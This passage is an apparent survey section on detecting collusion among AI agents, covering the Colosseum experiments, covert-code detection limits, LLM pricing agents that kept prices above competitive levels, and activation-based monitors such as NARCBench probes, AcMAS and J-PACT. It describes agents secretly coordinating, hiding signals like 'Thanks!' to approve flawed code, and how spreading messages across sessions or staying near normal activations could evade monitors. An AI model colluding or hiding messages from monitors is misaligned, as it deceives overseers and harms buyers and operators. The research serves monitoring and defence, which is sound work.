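*Colosseum* also compared what agents wrote with what they did. It gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel, without any hint that they should collude, and repeated this with 19 models. A language-model judge rated the conversations for collusion on a scale from 0 to 5, and the paper used the regret measures to evaluate the agents' actions.

With the private channel, the judge's score rose by an average of 0.51 (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). The coalition advantage rose by 0.31, but its interval was −0.52 to 1.19, so the channel may have had no effect on actions. The advantage rose for 11 of the 19 models, about what chance would produce. GPT-4.1-mini showed a clear gain when the researchers extended its test to 50 random starting points, but they had chosen it for the longer test because its first result was high.

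Even agents told to collude didn't always succeed. Agents running on Kimi-K2-Instruct planned together in the private channel but then made choices that gained them little, even though better options were available on their turns. Letting them choose first made no significant difference. *Colosseum* calls this "collusion on paper". In other tests, colluders used persuasion to steer their teammates but then claimed the same ticket as each other, which increased their own regret by up to 2.77 times. A monitor that relied on actions alone could mistake this for ordinary confusion.

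Some of the gap between talk and action may come from the judge. Its rankings agreed fairly well with those of three people who rated 36 of the conversations on a simple question about whether collusion occurred (a rank correlation of 0.67). The agreement was weaker on two questions about manipulating other agents (0.37 and 0.42). The private channel also gave the pair more room to talk, which could have raised the score even if secrecy had no effect.

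Finding a plan is useful even when no action matches it, because the same agents might succeed on another task. An advantage is harder to interpret when the operator has found no plan. The agents may have hidden their arrangement, or they may have had better options at the time.

### Combining tests when the code is unknown

A pair of agents can also use a code, such as the "Thanks!" that means the reviewer should approve. A monitor can detect the code without decoding it if the agents' later choices depend on it. One run of a system may contain only a few such choices, so *Audit the Whisper* (Tailor, 2025) combines several tests over repeated runs. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) describes Tailor's method as a detector that relies on mutual information and needs no access to the models. Ghanem objects that the method adapts only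 to codes from a fixed family and that the agents had no tools in its test settings.

Ghanem's own design is for agents that belong to different companies, where a monitor sees messages, tool calls and timing but none of the models' internals. It combines five kinds of evidence:

- the mutual information between an agent's output and a result such as who wins a contract, measured across runs;
- a shuffle test like the one Murtuza ran on wiki edits, applied to the pairing of agents and results;
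- unusual word patterns compared with ordinary messages;
- the timing of messages and actions;
- the order and contents of tool calls.

The shuffle test gives a score $s = (g - \mu)/\sigma$, where $g$ is the statistic for the real pairing and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation over the shuffled pairings. If two agents benefit from the same decision in 60 runs, and shuffling gives 40 on average with a standard deviation of 5, the score is 4. A small model then combines all the evidence into one number, and the monitor sets its alarm threshold using runs without collusion.

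The shuffle test assumes that honest agents are interchangeable. This assumption fails if one supplier is cheaper or one reviewer specialises in tax, and it would have failed for the road builders without their cost data. The mutual information measure assumes that honest agents' outputs contain no information about the result. Setting the threshold on honest runs corrects for this only if those runs had the same mix of roles, models and public signals as the runs being monitored.

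Ghanem also derives a limit on any detector of this kind. Let $\alpha$ be the false-alarm rate, and let $\epsilon$ be the relative entropy between honest and collusive records, a measure of how far the two differ statistically. Then

$$\text{recall} \le \alpha + \sqrt{\epsilon/2}.$$

If colluders keep $\epsilon$ down to 0.005 for a single decision, a monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate can catch at most 6% of cases from that decision alone. Over 100 independent decisions, however, $\epsilon$ adds up to 0.5 and the maximum detection rate rises to 51%. If a monitor starts afresh with each session, colluders can exploit this by spreading a message over many sessions. Ghanem suggests linking sessions through stable agent identities, which is far easier for a single operator than for a group of companies.

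Nobody yet knows how well the detector works. The paper describes an experiment in which an adversary keeps rewriting its code to escape detection, but the numbers in the results tables are placeholders for measurements still to come. The limit is a mathematical result and doesn't depend on those measurements.

### Prices that rose without an agreement

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), two GPT-4 agents that couldn't communicate with each other each set the price of one firm's product for 300 rounds. Each agent saw past prices, its own sales and profits, and its own notes. They were instructed to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of cooperating or avoiding price wars.

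Each unit in this market cost the firms 1. Competition would lead to a price of about 1.47, and a monopolist controlling both firms would charge about 1.93. The two prompts differed by only a few lines. One pointed out that a lower price than the competitor's usually sells more, and prices under it averaged 1.69 over the last 50 rounds. The other instead repeated that the agent shouldn't undermine profitability. Prices under that prompt were even higher, and total profits came close to a monopolist's. In a later version of the paper, Fish and colleagues report that the findings also hold for GPT-5.2.

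A classic explanation for high prices without an agreement is that each seller expects a price cut to provoke retaliation. To look for this, Fish and colleagues predicted each price from the agent's own previous price and its rival's:

$$p_i^t = a_i + \gamma\, p_i^{t-1} + \delta\, p_j^{t-1} + \text{error}.$$

Under the prompt with the higher prices, $\gamma$ was 0.48 and $\delta$ was 0.10. So when a rival cut its price by 10 cents, the agent cut its own by about 1 cent in the next round, or about 2 cents eventually if the rival kept its price down. Under the other prompt, $\delta$ was only 0.02. These results fit retaliation but don't prove it, because a competitive seller would also lower its price somewhat after a rival did.

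The agents' notes provide better evidence. Fish and colleagues reset the runs to early rounds and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. This raised prices by 0.039 on average, while sentences about undercutting the rival lowered them by 0.038. The plans therefore influenced prices, but the size of the effect is uncertain because the researchers also erased the agents' other notes. A monitor reading the original plans would have found few signs of collusion. Of their 88,419 sentences, 239 mentioned a price war, and nearly all of those were about avoiding one, which is also sensible for an honest business. *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) argues that monitoring chains of thought cannot detect collusion between pricing agents.

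A test of conditional independence wouldn't catch these agents either. They set their prices at the same time, knowing only the past, so once the monitor accounts for the price history, their choices in each round are independent. Comparing their prices with the competitive price does reveal the problem, but it requires knowing costs and demand. Fish and colleagues knew both because they had designed the market.

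The size of the effect varies with the model. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. With the more profitable prompt, prices ended above the competitive level in 76% of runs and exceeded the monopoly price in about 5%. With the other prompt, prices ended above the competitive level in 29% of runs and never exceeded the monopoly price. Both studies paired agents running the same model, so some of the result may come from a shared tendency to price high.

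In Anthropic's August 2026 experiment, three to eight agents with identical wholesale costs competed on price. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". When the researchers removed all direct channels, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Anthropic calls both cases collusion. The evidence is weaker for the case without direct channels, because sellers with identical costs would also charge identical prices under perfect competition, and Anthropic doesn't report how high the prices were.

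### Whether a high price is enough

Fish and colleagues define algorithmic collusion broadly, as any outcome where learning programs produce prices above the competitive level without a human designing them to. The argument for this definition is that buyers pay the same whether or not the sellers agreed. Requiring an agreement would also exclude the programs most able to keep prices high without one. A merchant could ask a chatbot whether it would collude, get a sincere-sounding "no", and still end up charging cartel prices.

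The argument against this definition is that it depends only on the outcome, and high prices have other causes, including poor pricing by agents that don't respond to each other. The definition also covers cases without an agreement, which the law usually requires, and *Who Leads and Who Collects* adds that it is hard to decide who is liable when no human intended to collude. Firms may not know what strategy their software has learned, but that doesn't necessarily excuse them. Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance" (quoted by Fish and colleagues).

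Under the working definition used for the billing team, agents that keep prices high for two rival sellers aren't colluding, because their operators asked them to make a profit. If a single operator runs both agents and wants low prices, for example in a marketplace it owns, keeping prices high conflicts with their task. It then counts as collusion only if the agents coordinated, and reacting to each other's prices is a borderline case.

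A monitor is safer reporting separately how far the outcome is from the competitive or cooperative one and what evidence there is of an arrangement, because the distinction affects what the operator should do next. Closing a private channel can stop agents that bargain through it, but not agents that need only the public prices to coordinate. In Garra's market, two measures lowered prices without requiring proof of an agreement. A warning in the prompt reduced high prices but did not eliminate them, while charging the agents expected damages for overpricing brought prices close to the competitive level.

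## Signals inside the models

Colluding agents can choose their words, contacts and even prices with a monitor in mind, but they probably have less control over their activations. A reviewing agent that approves bad code whenever a note ends in "Thanks!" has to process that word differently from an ordinary thank-you, so its activations have to differ somewhere. To use such differences, a monitor needs a score for each agent and a way to combine these scores into one judgement about the group.

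### From activations to a score for each agent

Rose and colleagues train their probes on simulated committee meetings. Two of the four agents have private instructions to push the committee toward the worse of two options. Training works as follows:

1. The software records the activations at the end of each agent's public messages, at a layer near the middle of the model. It averages them over three rounds of discussion, which leaves one list of numbers per agent (5,120 numbers for the model Qwen3-32B).
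2. It labels each list "colluder" or "honest". There were 36 usable meetings, so 72 lists of each kind.
3. It rescales every number to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
4. A logistic regression, a standard method for separating two classes, gives each number a weight, so that the weighted sum tends to be high for colluders and low for honest agents.

Scaled to length 1, the weights form a direction $d$. If $z_j$ is the rescaled activations of a new agent $j$, the agent's score is

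$$s_j = z_j \cdot d.$$

Suppose the activations had only two numbers and $d = (0.8, 0.6)$. An agent with activations $(2, 2)$ would score $1.6 + 1.2 = 2.8$, and one with $(0.5, -0.5)$ would score $0.4 - 0.3 = 0.1$. Scoring takes one multiplication per number, which is negligible compared with running the model. Each model needs its own probe, because the same position in the list of activations means something different in another model.

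More elaborate probes did worse on tasks outside the training set. On Qwen3-32B, logistic regression averaged an AUROC of 0.81 on these tasks, compared with 0.56 for a small neural network. With only 144 training examples, a flexible probe can easily fit quirks of the committee meetings.

As a check, Rose and colleagues trained a probe to separate two random halves of the honest agents, and it did no better than chance. This makes a general flaw in the data unlikely. But only the colluders had instructions to collude, and *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* later found that such probes mostly detect those instructions.

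### Nobody, or some unknown subgroup

Suppose five agents score 2.8, 2.6, 0.1, −0.2 and 0.0. The monitor has to determine whether no agents are colluding or some subgroup of at least two is. Any of 26 possible subgroups could be the colluding one.

The choice would be easy if there were only one suspected group $G$ and the monitor knew the distribution of scores with and without collusion. The monitor could divide the probability of the observed scores $s$ if $G$ colludes, $p_G(s)$, by their probability if nobody does, $p_0(s)$, and raise an alarm when the ratio is above a threshold. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test has higher recall at the same false-alarm rate.

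With many possible groups, the monitor can use the one that fits the scores best. This is the generalised likelihood-ratio test:

$$\Lambda_{\max} = \max_G \frac{p_G(s)}{p_0(s)}.$$

If the monitor also doesn't know how much collusion raises the scores, it uses the best-fitting value for that too. Alternatively, it can average over the groups, giving each a weight $\pi(G)$:

$$\Lambda_{\text{avg}} = \sum_G \pi(G)\,\frac{p_G(s)}{p_0(s)}.$$

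Suppose honest scores vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and collusion raises each colluding agent's score by 2. The best-fitting group is the first two agents, and the observed scores are about 900 times as likely if those two collude as if nobody does. The equally weighted average of this likelihood ratio over all 26 groups is only about 51, because most of the groups fit badly. The two results aren't directly comparable, so each test needs its own threshold.

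By the same lemma, the averaged test has the best average recall if the weights match how often each group really colludes. Nobody knows those frequencies. Rose and colleagues know of no test that is best against every possible group, and think it unlikely that one exists, because the best choice depends on how many agents show signs of collusion and how strongly. A calculation with ten agents shows how much this can matter. Both tests have a false-alarm rate of 1%:

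| What collusion does to the scores | Recall using the highest score | Recall using the sum of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Raises one agent's score by 4 | 82% | 14% |
| Raises all ten scores by 1 | 17% | 80% |

### Scanning for the subgroup

A scan statistic searches for the subset that stands out most. Statisticians first developed it to find unusual regions on a map. For a candidate group $C$, it is

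$$S(C) = \frac{\text{mean score in } C - \text{mean score outside } C}{\sqrt{1/|C| + 1/|\text{rest}|}},$$

where $|C|$ and $|\text{rest}|$ are the numbers of agents inside and outside the group. The denominator corrects for group size. An average over one or two agents varies more by chance than an average over many, so a small group needs a larger gap to get the same result.

For any given size, the group with the highest scores gives the largest $S$. The monitor can therefore sort the agents and check only the top one, the top two and so on:

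| Candidate group | Mean inside | Mean outside | $S(C)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top one | 2.80 | 0.63 | 1.95 |
| Top two | 2.70 | −0.03 | 2.99 |
| Top three | 1.83 | −0.10 | 2.12 |
| Top four | 1.38 | −0.20 | 1.41 |

The top two agents stand out most, so the scan flags them as the suspects. For groups of two or more that leave some agents outside, the scan is also the generalised likelihood-ratio test when honest and colluding scores have the same known standard deviation $\sigma$ and unknown averages. The logarithm of the ratio is then $S(C)^2/2\sigma^2$.

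If the operator had picked this pair in advance, honest agents whose scores have a standard deviation of 1 would reach 2.99 about once in 700 runs. But the scan chose the pair from 30 groups, counting single agents, so the chance that at least one group scores that high could be as much as 4%. The operator should therefore set the threshold by running the whole scan on runs with honest agents. The scan also compares agents only with each other, so it would find nothing if all five colluded and had similar scores.

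### NARCBench and its three tiers

HELIOS is Rose and colleagues' name for their framework of probes and group tests. They evaluate it on NARCBench, which has three tiers:

| Tier | What four agents do | How two of them collude | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | Debate a decision, such as who should get a liver transplant, and vote | Argue for the worse option and hide the real reason | 100 |
| Transfer | Six other kinds of work, including code review, stock analysis and news writing | Split up the deception, for example by submitting flawed code and approving it | 72 |
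| Stego | Play blackjack and chat at the table | One counts cards and passes the count to the other in code | 40 |

Half the runs in each tier have no colluders. In blackjack, the colluders invent a new code before each game. In one game, a complaint about the weather meant the count was bad and the partner should sit out the next hand.

Rose and colleagues compare five ways to combine the agents:

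- the highest probe score in the group;
- the average of the two highest scores minus the average of the other two, which is the scan with the group size fixed at two (apart from a constant factor);
- a classifier that uses the variance, range and average of the scores, and the gap between the top two and the rest;
- a classifier that uses all four agents' activations, sorted by probe score;
- the average similarity between agents' activations, which doesn't use the probe.

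On Core, at least one method reached an AUROC of 1.00 for every model, even though the test meetings came from subject areas left out of training. For the other tiers, Rose and colleagues trained on Core alone:

| Model | Transfer, best method | Transfer, worst method | Stego, best method | Stego, worst method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.93 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.88 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
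| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.86 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.40 |

The near-perfect Stego results are striking because the probes were trained on committee debates and tested on a card game. But an operator has to choose a method before seeing the results, and the best method varied. On Transfer, measuring the similarity between activations was the best method for GPT-OSS-20B and the worst for the other three models. GPT-OSS-20B also refused or failed to collude in every attempt in three of the six Transfer families, so its average covers only the remaining three families.

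Results also varied by task. On Llama-3.1-70B, the best method reached 1.00 on sabotaged code reviews but only 0.77 on biased entries in a knowledge base. When Rose and colleagues doubled the group to eight agents on Qwen3-32B, the blackjack results stayed close to 1.00. On Transfer, the best method fell to between 0.64 and 0.74, depending on how many agents colluded.

At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best method on Llama-3.1-70B caught only 38% of the collusive Transfer runs. That false-alarm rate is uncertain because Transfer has only 36 honest runs. A 1% rate means the monitor flagged none of them, and a monitor with a true rate as high as 8% could do the same by chance. In the blackjack games, the similarity method caught every collusive run at the same nominal rate, but there were only 20 honest runs to test it against.

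### Adding up evidence over rounds

If one check isn't enough, a monitor can check after every round and combine the results. Repeated checks against a fixed threshold would eventually flag honest agents by chance, so HELIOS includes a method that prevents this.

In each round, the monitor computes $p$, the chance that honest agents would look at least as suspicious as the observed agents do. It converts $p$ into a factor, for example $1/(2\sqrt{p})$, which averages 1 when everyone is honest. It multiplies the factors from all rounds so far and raises an alarm if the product reaches 100. Ville's inequality guarantees that at most 1% of honest runs trigger an alarm, however long they last.

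| Round | $p$ | Factor | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.7 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 2.5 | 8.8 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 5.0 | 44 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 3.5 | 156 |

The alarm comes in round five, although no single round would have triggered it. The guarantee holds only if each $p$ is accurate given everything that happened earlier. This could be hard to achieve in a conversation, where every message builds on earlier ones. Rose and colleagues have not yet tested the method on NARCBench.

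### Reading the same card games as text

The blackjack tier also allows a comparison with text monitors. Rose and colleagues had two language models judge the table talk from 20 collusive and 20 honest games:

| Judge | What it was given | Collusive games caught | Honest games flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | A request to look for anything suspicious | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | A description of the card-counting threat | 3 | 0 |
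| Qwen3-32B | The description and examples with other codes | 2 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | Examples from Core | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | A request to look for anything suspicious | 20 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | A description of the card-counting threat | 19 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | The description and examples of coded games | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Examples from Core | 11 | 0 |

The rows with Core examples are the fairest comparison, because the probes had also learned from Core. In those rows, the stronger judge caught 11 of 20 games. But it made no mistakes after seeing examples of coded games, so the text contained enough information to tell coded games from the others. An operator who has already caught one card-counting team could probably catch the next by reading the text, so the probes' advantage is with schemes that nobody has anticipated.

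Collusion also showed in the bets, since the colluding partner's bets had an average correlation of 0.42 with the card count, while everyone else's was close to zero. In individual games the partner's correlation ranged from −0.88 to 0.95, partly because some pairs used their code badly and partly because a game lasts only eight hands. A test on the bets would therefore need several games by the same pair, whereas the probes could flag a single game even if the scheme was losing money.

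### Collusion that nobody instructed

Rose and colleagues also tried their Core-trained methods on agents that, unlike the colluders in NARCBench, had not been told to collude. In one set-up, two agents reviewed each other's work over ten rounds, but a bug cut their messages short, so neither could check the other's work properly. Some agents approved it anyway. Rose and colleagues counted 229 of 480 rounds as collusive, and the agents mentioned coordinating in their written explanations in only two of those.

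The classifier on sorted activations had an AUROC of 0.73 on these 229 rounds, and the similarity between activations had an AUROC of 0.64. The other three methods, which use only the probe scores, were at chance. Rose and colleagues say that some of the agents may have judged badly rather than colluded, in which case even a perfect collusion detector would score poorly on these labels.

The other set-up imitated the OpenAI incident. Agents could find a request for help on a shared message board and post a solution. In 1,152 runs with four agents each, only four agents posted one. The gap between the top two scores and the rest had an AUROC of 0.74 here, though it had been useless on the reviews. This result is very weak evidence, because there were so few positive cases and the probe was carried over from a different model by truncating its list of weights.

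### Measuring drift from normal

A monitor that has no examples of collusion can instead learn what normal activations look like. AcMAS, the system that Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) present in *When Agents Go Rogue*, does this with the final layer's activations at the last token of each response. It rescales the activations from a set of normal runs to length 1 and averages them into a prototype $\mu$. An agent with activations $h$ then has the drift

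$$\delta = 1 - \cos(h, \mu),$$

where the cosine is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. AcMAS flags the agent if $\delta$ exceeds a threshold, which Xu and colleagues set at 0.12. This corresponds to an angle of about 28 degrees. If $\mu$ pointed along $(1, 0)$, an agent at $(0.96, 0.28)$ would have a drift of 0.04 and pass, while one at $(0.6, 0.8)$ would have a drift of 0.4.

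When agents work in synchronised rounds, AcMAS keeps updating the prototype with activations from agents it classifies as normal, but it leaves the prototype fixed when they work at their own pace. Either way, the check takes about 3 milliseconds per response, or 0.2% of the model's running time.

Xu and colleagues tested AcMAS on agents that an attacker had compromised through misinformation in prompts, misleading tool outputs or false memories. AcMAS caught 92–95% of them, with false-alarm rates of 4–7%. BlindGuard, one of the graph-based detectors, caught about 60% when agents worked in rounds, with false-alarm rates of 30–35%. When agents worked at their own pace, BlindGuard flagged normal agents more often than compromised ones, while AcMAS did almost as well as before.

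AcMAS can also shift a flagged agent's activations toward the prototype and have the model regenerate its response, which keeps the agent in the team. In the tests, 96–100% of tasks then ran to completion, and attacks succeeded in 2–5% of cases, compared with 85–91% without a defence.

None of these attacks was collusion. Xu and colleagues report that compromised agents' activations are more like each other than like those of normal agents, which might help to identify a colluding group. But the detector doesn't use this similarity and scores each agent separately. It could therefore flag two agents without any evidence that they were working together. It would also miss two colluders whose activations stayed close to normal.

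The prototype also depends on the choice of normal runs. About 50 are enough, but AcMAS performs worse in an unfamiliar domain until it has 50 to 100 normal runs from that domain. As with GUARDIAN, collusion already present in these runs would pass as normal. Xu and colleagues leave open whether an attacker could shift the activations slowly enough to avoid detection.

### Turning activations into words

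*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, which translates activations into words. This could help an investigator see what an agent was processing when it was flagged, which neither a probe score nor a drift shows.

A model has a fixed matrix $W_U$ that turns its final-layer activations into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Activations from earlier layers are in a different format. To translate them, Gurnee and colleagues calculate how a small change at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ would affect the final layer at that position and later ones. These rates of change form a matrix called the Jacobian. Averaging over positions and 1,000 prompts gives

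$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}(t')}{\partial h_\ell(t)}\right], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$, rescaling the result and applying $W_U$ gives a score for each token. The highest-scoring tokens are words that the activation tends to make the model say, now or later, in a typical context. Averaging over many prompts removes effects specific to any one prompt.

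In one demonstration, a model was told to concentrate on citrus fruits and then copied a sentence about a painting. The top word the lens showed was "orange". In a model that the researchers had trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick".

The lens can also express part of an activation as a weighted sum of a few token directions, usually at most 25. The set of all such sums is called the J-space. These sums never accounted for more than a tenth of the variation in activations, and the basic lens can't represent a concept that takes more than one token to write. A plan could therefore be in the activations but missing from the words the lens produces.

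Molinari and Bettineschi (2026), in *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space*, applied the lens to DeepSeek-V4-Flash agents on NARCBench. Just before replying, 86 of 100 colluders in Core had words related to misrepresentation, concealment or remorse among their top tokens, compared with 33 when the same agents had honest instructions. The gap is probably somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers built the word lists from words common in the colluders' results.

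A test on the blackjack games provides stronger evidence because it changed the activations instead of only reading them. Molinari and Bettineschi swapped the directions for "HOT" and "Negative" in the partner that receives the secret count. The partner then decoded 57% of negative counts as hot, up from 2%. Swapping random pairs of words had no such effect. The partner's model was therefore using these directions to decode the message.

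### Concepts that only one pair shares

Molinari and Bettineschi's detector, J-PACT, looks for concepts that two agents share with each other more than with anyone else. It needs no examples of collusion. For each agent $i$ and concept $c$, let $z_{i,c}$ be the concept's share of the total weight in the agent's breakdown. Two agents share the concept to the degree

$$g_{ij,c} = \sqrt{z_{i,c}\, z_{j,c}},$$

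which is zero unless both have it. The contrast for the pair is

$$r_{ij,c} = \max\left(0,\; g_{ij,c} - \text{average sharing of } c \text{ between } i \text{ or } j \text{ and the other agents}\right).$$

Suppose the first two of four agents are colluding over the liver transplant:

| Concept | Shares of agents 1 to 4 | Shared by 1 and 2 | Average sharing with 3 and 4 | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
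| "conceal" | 0.16, 0.09, 0.01, 0 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| "patient" | 0.16, 0.16, 0.16, 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 |

The concept "patient" cancels out because all the agents are discussing patients. For each pair of agents, J-PACT averages the contrasts over layers and messages, then over all concepts on which the pair stood out at least once. The highest average among the six pairs is the suspicion score for the run.

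Molinari and Bettineschi compared J-PACT with NARCBench's trained probes and with a simple word list, which measures how strongly the activations point toward 18 words such as "fake" and "scheme". These are average AUROCs over four models:

| Tier | J-PACT | Trained probes | Word list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 0.921 | 0.993 | 0.745 |
| Stego | 0.991 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Transfer | 0.519 | 0.729 | 0.652 |

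J-PACT comes fairly close to the trained probes on Core without using any labels. The Stego result is less informative, since the word list did just as well. The card counters' private instructions list forbidden words, including "signal", "decode" and "scheme", all three of which are also on the word list.

J-PACT performs at chance on Transfer. It assumes that honest agents are interchangeable, so that only collusion would give two of them something in common that the others lack. But Transfer gives agents different roles, and two honest reviewers share reviewing concepts that a developer lacks. Transfer also provides only one observation per agent, but this can't be the main reason for the poor result, because J-PACT still reached 0.78 on Core and 0.88 on Stego from a single round. Different roles would cause the same problem in the billing team. Its two coders share much that the reviewer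 doesn't, so J-PACT could easily flag them when they are doing nothing wrong.

With four agents, J-PACT also can't distinguish the colluding pair from the honest one. Each pair's outsiders are the other pair, so both are measured against the same background. In 99% of the collusive Core runs that J-PACT flagged, its top pair was either the two colluders or the two honest agents, compared with 33% for random guessing. An investigator would still have to read both pairs' messages to find out which was colluding.

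### The access each method needs

| Method | What it records | What it needs in advance | Which agents it can compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| NARCBench probes | Middle-layer activations at the end of public messages | Labelled runs with colluding and honest agents | Agents on one model, in the tests so far |
| AcMAS | Final-layer activations at the end of each response | About 50 normal runs | Any, with a separate prototype for each model |
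| J-PACT | Activations at every layer the lens covers, at the end of public messages | A Jacobian lens for the model | Agents with the same model and role |

Only whoever runs a model can record its internal signals. Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?* (2026) describes the probes as relatively cheap and simple to run. Collecting the labelled runs is likely to be harder, because simulated collusion may not resemble real collusion.

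J-PACT doesn't need the labels, but it does need the lens. Lenses are already available for several open models. For any other model, someone has to compute the Jacobians, which requires access to the weights as well as the activations.

Teams whose agents run on different models are a problem for all three methods. Suppose the billing team's coders run on an open model and its reviewer on a closed one. The operator can score the coders but not the reviewer, so the scan can't include the reviewer in any group. If coder A and the reviewer are colluding, at best A will stand out alone. Even if every model were open, scores from different probes wouldn't be directly comparable. The operator would first have to rescale each model's scores using honest runs, so that a score of 2.8 is equally unusual for every agent.

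## What the detectors turn out to detect

The internal detectors scored high in tests where only the colluders had instructions to collude, so the probes may be detecting only those instructions. Mohsin and Rahman examined this in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (November 2026) by adding agents that receive the same instructions but refuse.

Probes for prompt injection have a similar weakness. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, trained a classifier only on position in the conversation and text lengths. It reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 on the usual test data without any access to the model.

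### A committee with refusers

In the main task, a committee of three to eight agents discusses a case for four public rounds and then votes between two options. The evidence supports one option, and colluders push for the other. During the first three rounds, some of the agents receive an extra private text, which differs between types of episode:

| Episode type | What the selected agents receive | Episodes | All of them voted for the worse option |
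|---|---|---|---|
| Collusion | A motive and instructions to steer the vote unnoticed, with a private channel if there are several of them | 1,000 | 41% |
| Refusal | The same, plus a note that they have decided not to take part | 300 | 4% |
| Honest coordination | An honest reason to compare notes, with the same private channel | 600 | 2% |
| Lone deceiver | The collusion instructions, with an order to act alone | 300 | 43% |
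| Open preference | A preference for the worse option, which they may disclose | 150 | 1% |
| Cost pressure | Nothing, but the chair publicly favours the worse option | 150 | – |
| Control | Nothing | 700 | – |
| Free choice | The collusion instructions, plus a note that the decision is theirs | 900 | – |
| Honest free choice | The honest reason, plus a similar note | 200 | – |

In a second task, a board of agents reviews a code change with a hidden flaw, such as a password written into the code. Mohsin and Rahman report that the benchmark has 2,500 committee and 1,476 code-review episodes, although the committee types they list add up to 4,300. The agents run on Qwen3-14B unless stated otherwise. Every private text has five wordings, and each test uses scenarios and wordings that were not in the probe's training data.

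The benchmark includes look-alike episodes because a probe reached an AUROC of 1.00 on an earlier version without them. That probe scored failed attempts as high as successful ones. It also flagged every lone "colluder", an agent with nobody to collude with.

### Reading the result off the votes

An episode counts as successful collusion if every colluder votes for the worse option. A monitor that runs after the vote can therefore find successful collusion by looking at the result. Mohsin and Rahman wrote a rule that flags any episode in which somebody voted for the worse option, and it reached an AUROC of 0.990 without using a model. Before the vote, the same rule catches nothing. The scores of two language-model judges dropped from 0.97 to 0.67 when they had to decide before the vote.

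According to the paper, NARCBench also scores its Core meetings after the vote, which may partly explain the perfect results on Core. It can't explain the blackjack results, because blackjack has no vote.

Honest review boards sometimes approve a flawed change too. On the review-board task, the vote rule still had an AUROC of 0.98, but at a 1% false-alarm rate it caught only 15% of successful collusion. Counting only successes also leaves out the 588 of 1,000 committee attempts that failed, which an operator would want to know about. The committee results below cover every attempt and come from before the vote, unless stated otherwise.

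### Agents that received the instructions and refused

The refusers get exactly the same instructions and private invitation as the colluders. Mohsin and Rahman used NARCBench's method to train a probe on colluders and honest agents. The probe separated colluders from refusers with an AUROC of 0.46, which is no better than guessing, and did little better at separating colluders from honest coordinators (0.60). At a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught 6% of the attempts to collude.

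AcMAS, which flags agents whose activations drift from normal, did the same. Xu and colleagues haven't released its code, so the test used a reconstruction. It flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers. Flagging refusers might be acceptable, since AcMAS is meant to find compromised agents and a refuser has received a malicious instruction. But it also flagged 76% of the honest coordinators, compared with 19% of agents that received nothing.

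The natural remedy is to add refusers and the other look-alikes to the training data, labeled as innocent. The resulting probe looks excellent, catching 86% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate and 70% at 0.1%.

However, a refuser's prompt contains a note that a colluder's prompt lacks, so the probe could succeed by detecting the note's absence. To test this, Mohsin and Rahman removed the instructions and private messages from the context and reran the model on the agents' public messages. The AUROC for distinguishing colluders from refusers fell from 1.00 to 0.61.

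Repeating the test gave 0.75 on code review, 0.77 on Qwen3-32B and 0.80 on Mistral-Small-24B. The criterion for confirming the finding, set in advance, was 0.75 or less, so only the code review result met it, and narrowly. The instructions seem to account for most of the separation, with a remainder that varies by model.

One could object that the probe never saw such shortened contexts in training and might fail on them for that reason alone. Two other comparisons leave the prompt intact:

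- In some collusion episodes the colluders made no private deal and didn't vote for the worse option. The probe still flagged 59% of these, compared with 90% of episodes where the colluders acted and 5% of refusal episodes.
- In the free-choice episodes, agents that joined scored 4.9 standard deviations above a normal message on average. Agents that refused scored 2.2 above it, even though their prompts were the same.

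A classifier using four surface features, such as message length and speaking position, separated colluders from control agents with an AUROC of 0.88. Its AUROC was only 0.54 when separating colluders from agents that refused to collude. Comparing colluders only with control agents is therefore too easy a test to show much about a probe.

### How much the public record contains

The same probe beat every text monitor by a wide margin, which could mean that the text monitors are poor or that the text contains little evidence. To find out which, Mohsin and Rahman had a language model label the option each message supported. Its labels matched the majority view of three people on 97% of a sample of 60 messages.

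In 57% of the committee attempts, no colluder argued for the worse option in public before the vote. On code review the figure was 52%. A monitor that looks for agents pushing the wrong option would miss these attempts. About one in seven of them succeeded, and these successes made up only 19% of successful attempts.

They then gave a classifier every agent's position in every round. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught 5% of committee collusion attempts and 36% of code-review attempts. Mohsin and Rahman treat this as an upper bound on what any reader of the public record can achieve. That claim is somewhat too strong, because a word-count classifier caught 20% of the committee attempts and the better of two language-model judges caught 25%, so the wording must carry some evidence beyond the positions. All of these rates are still far below the probe's 86%.

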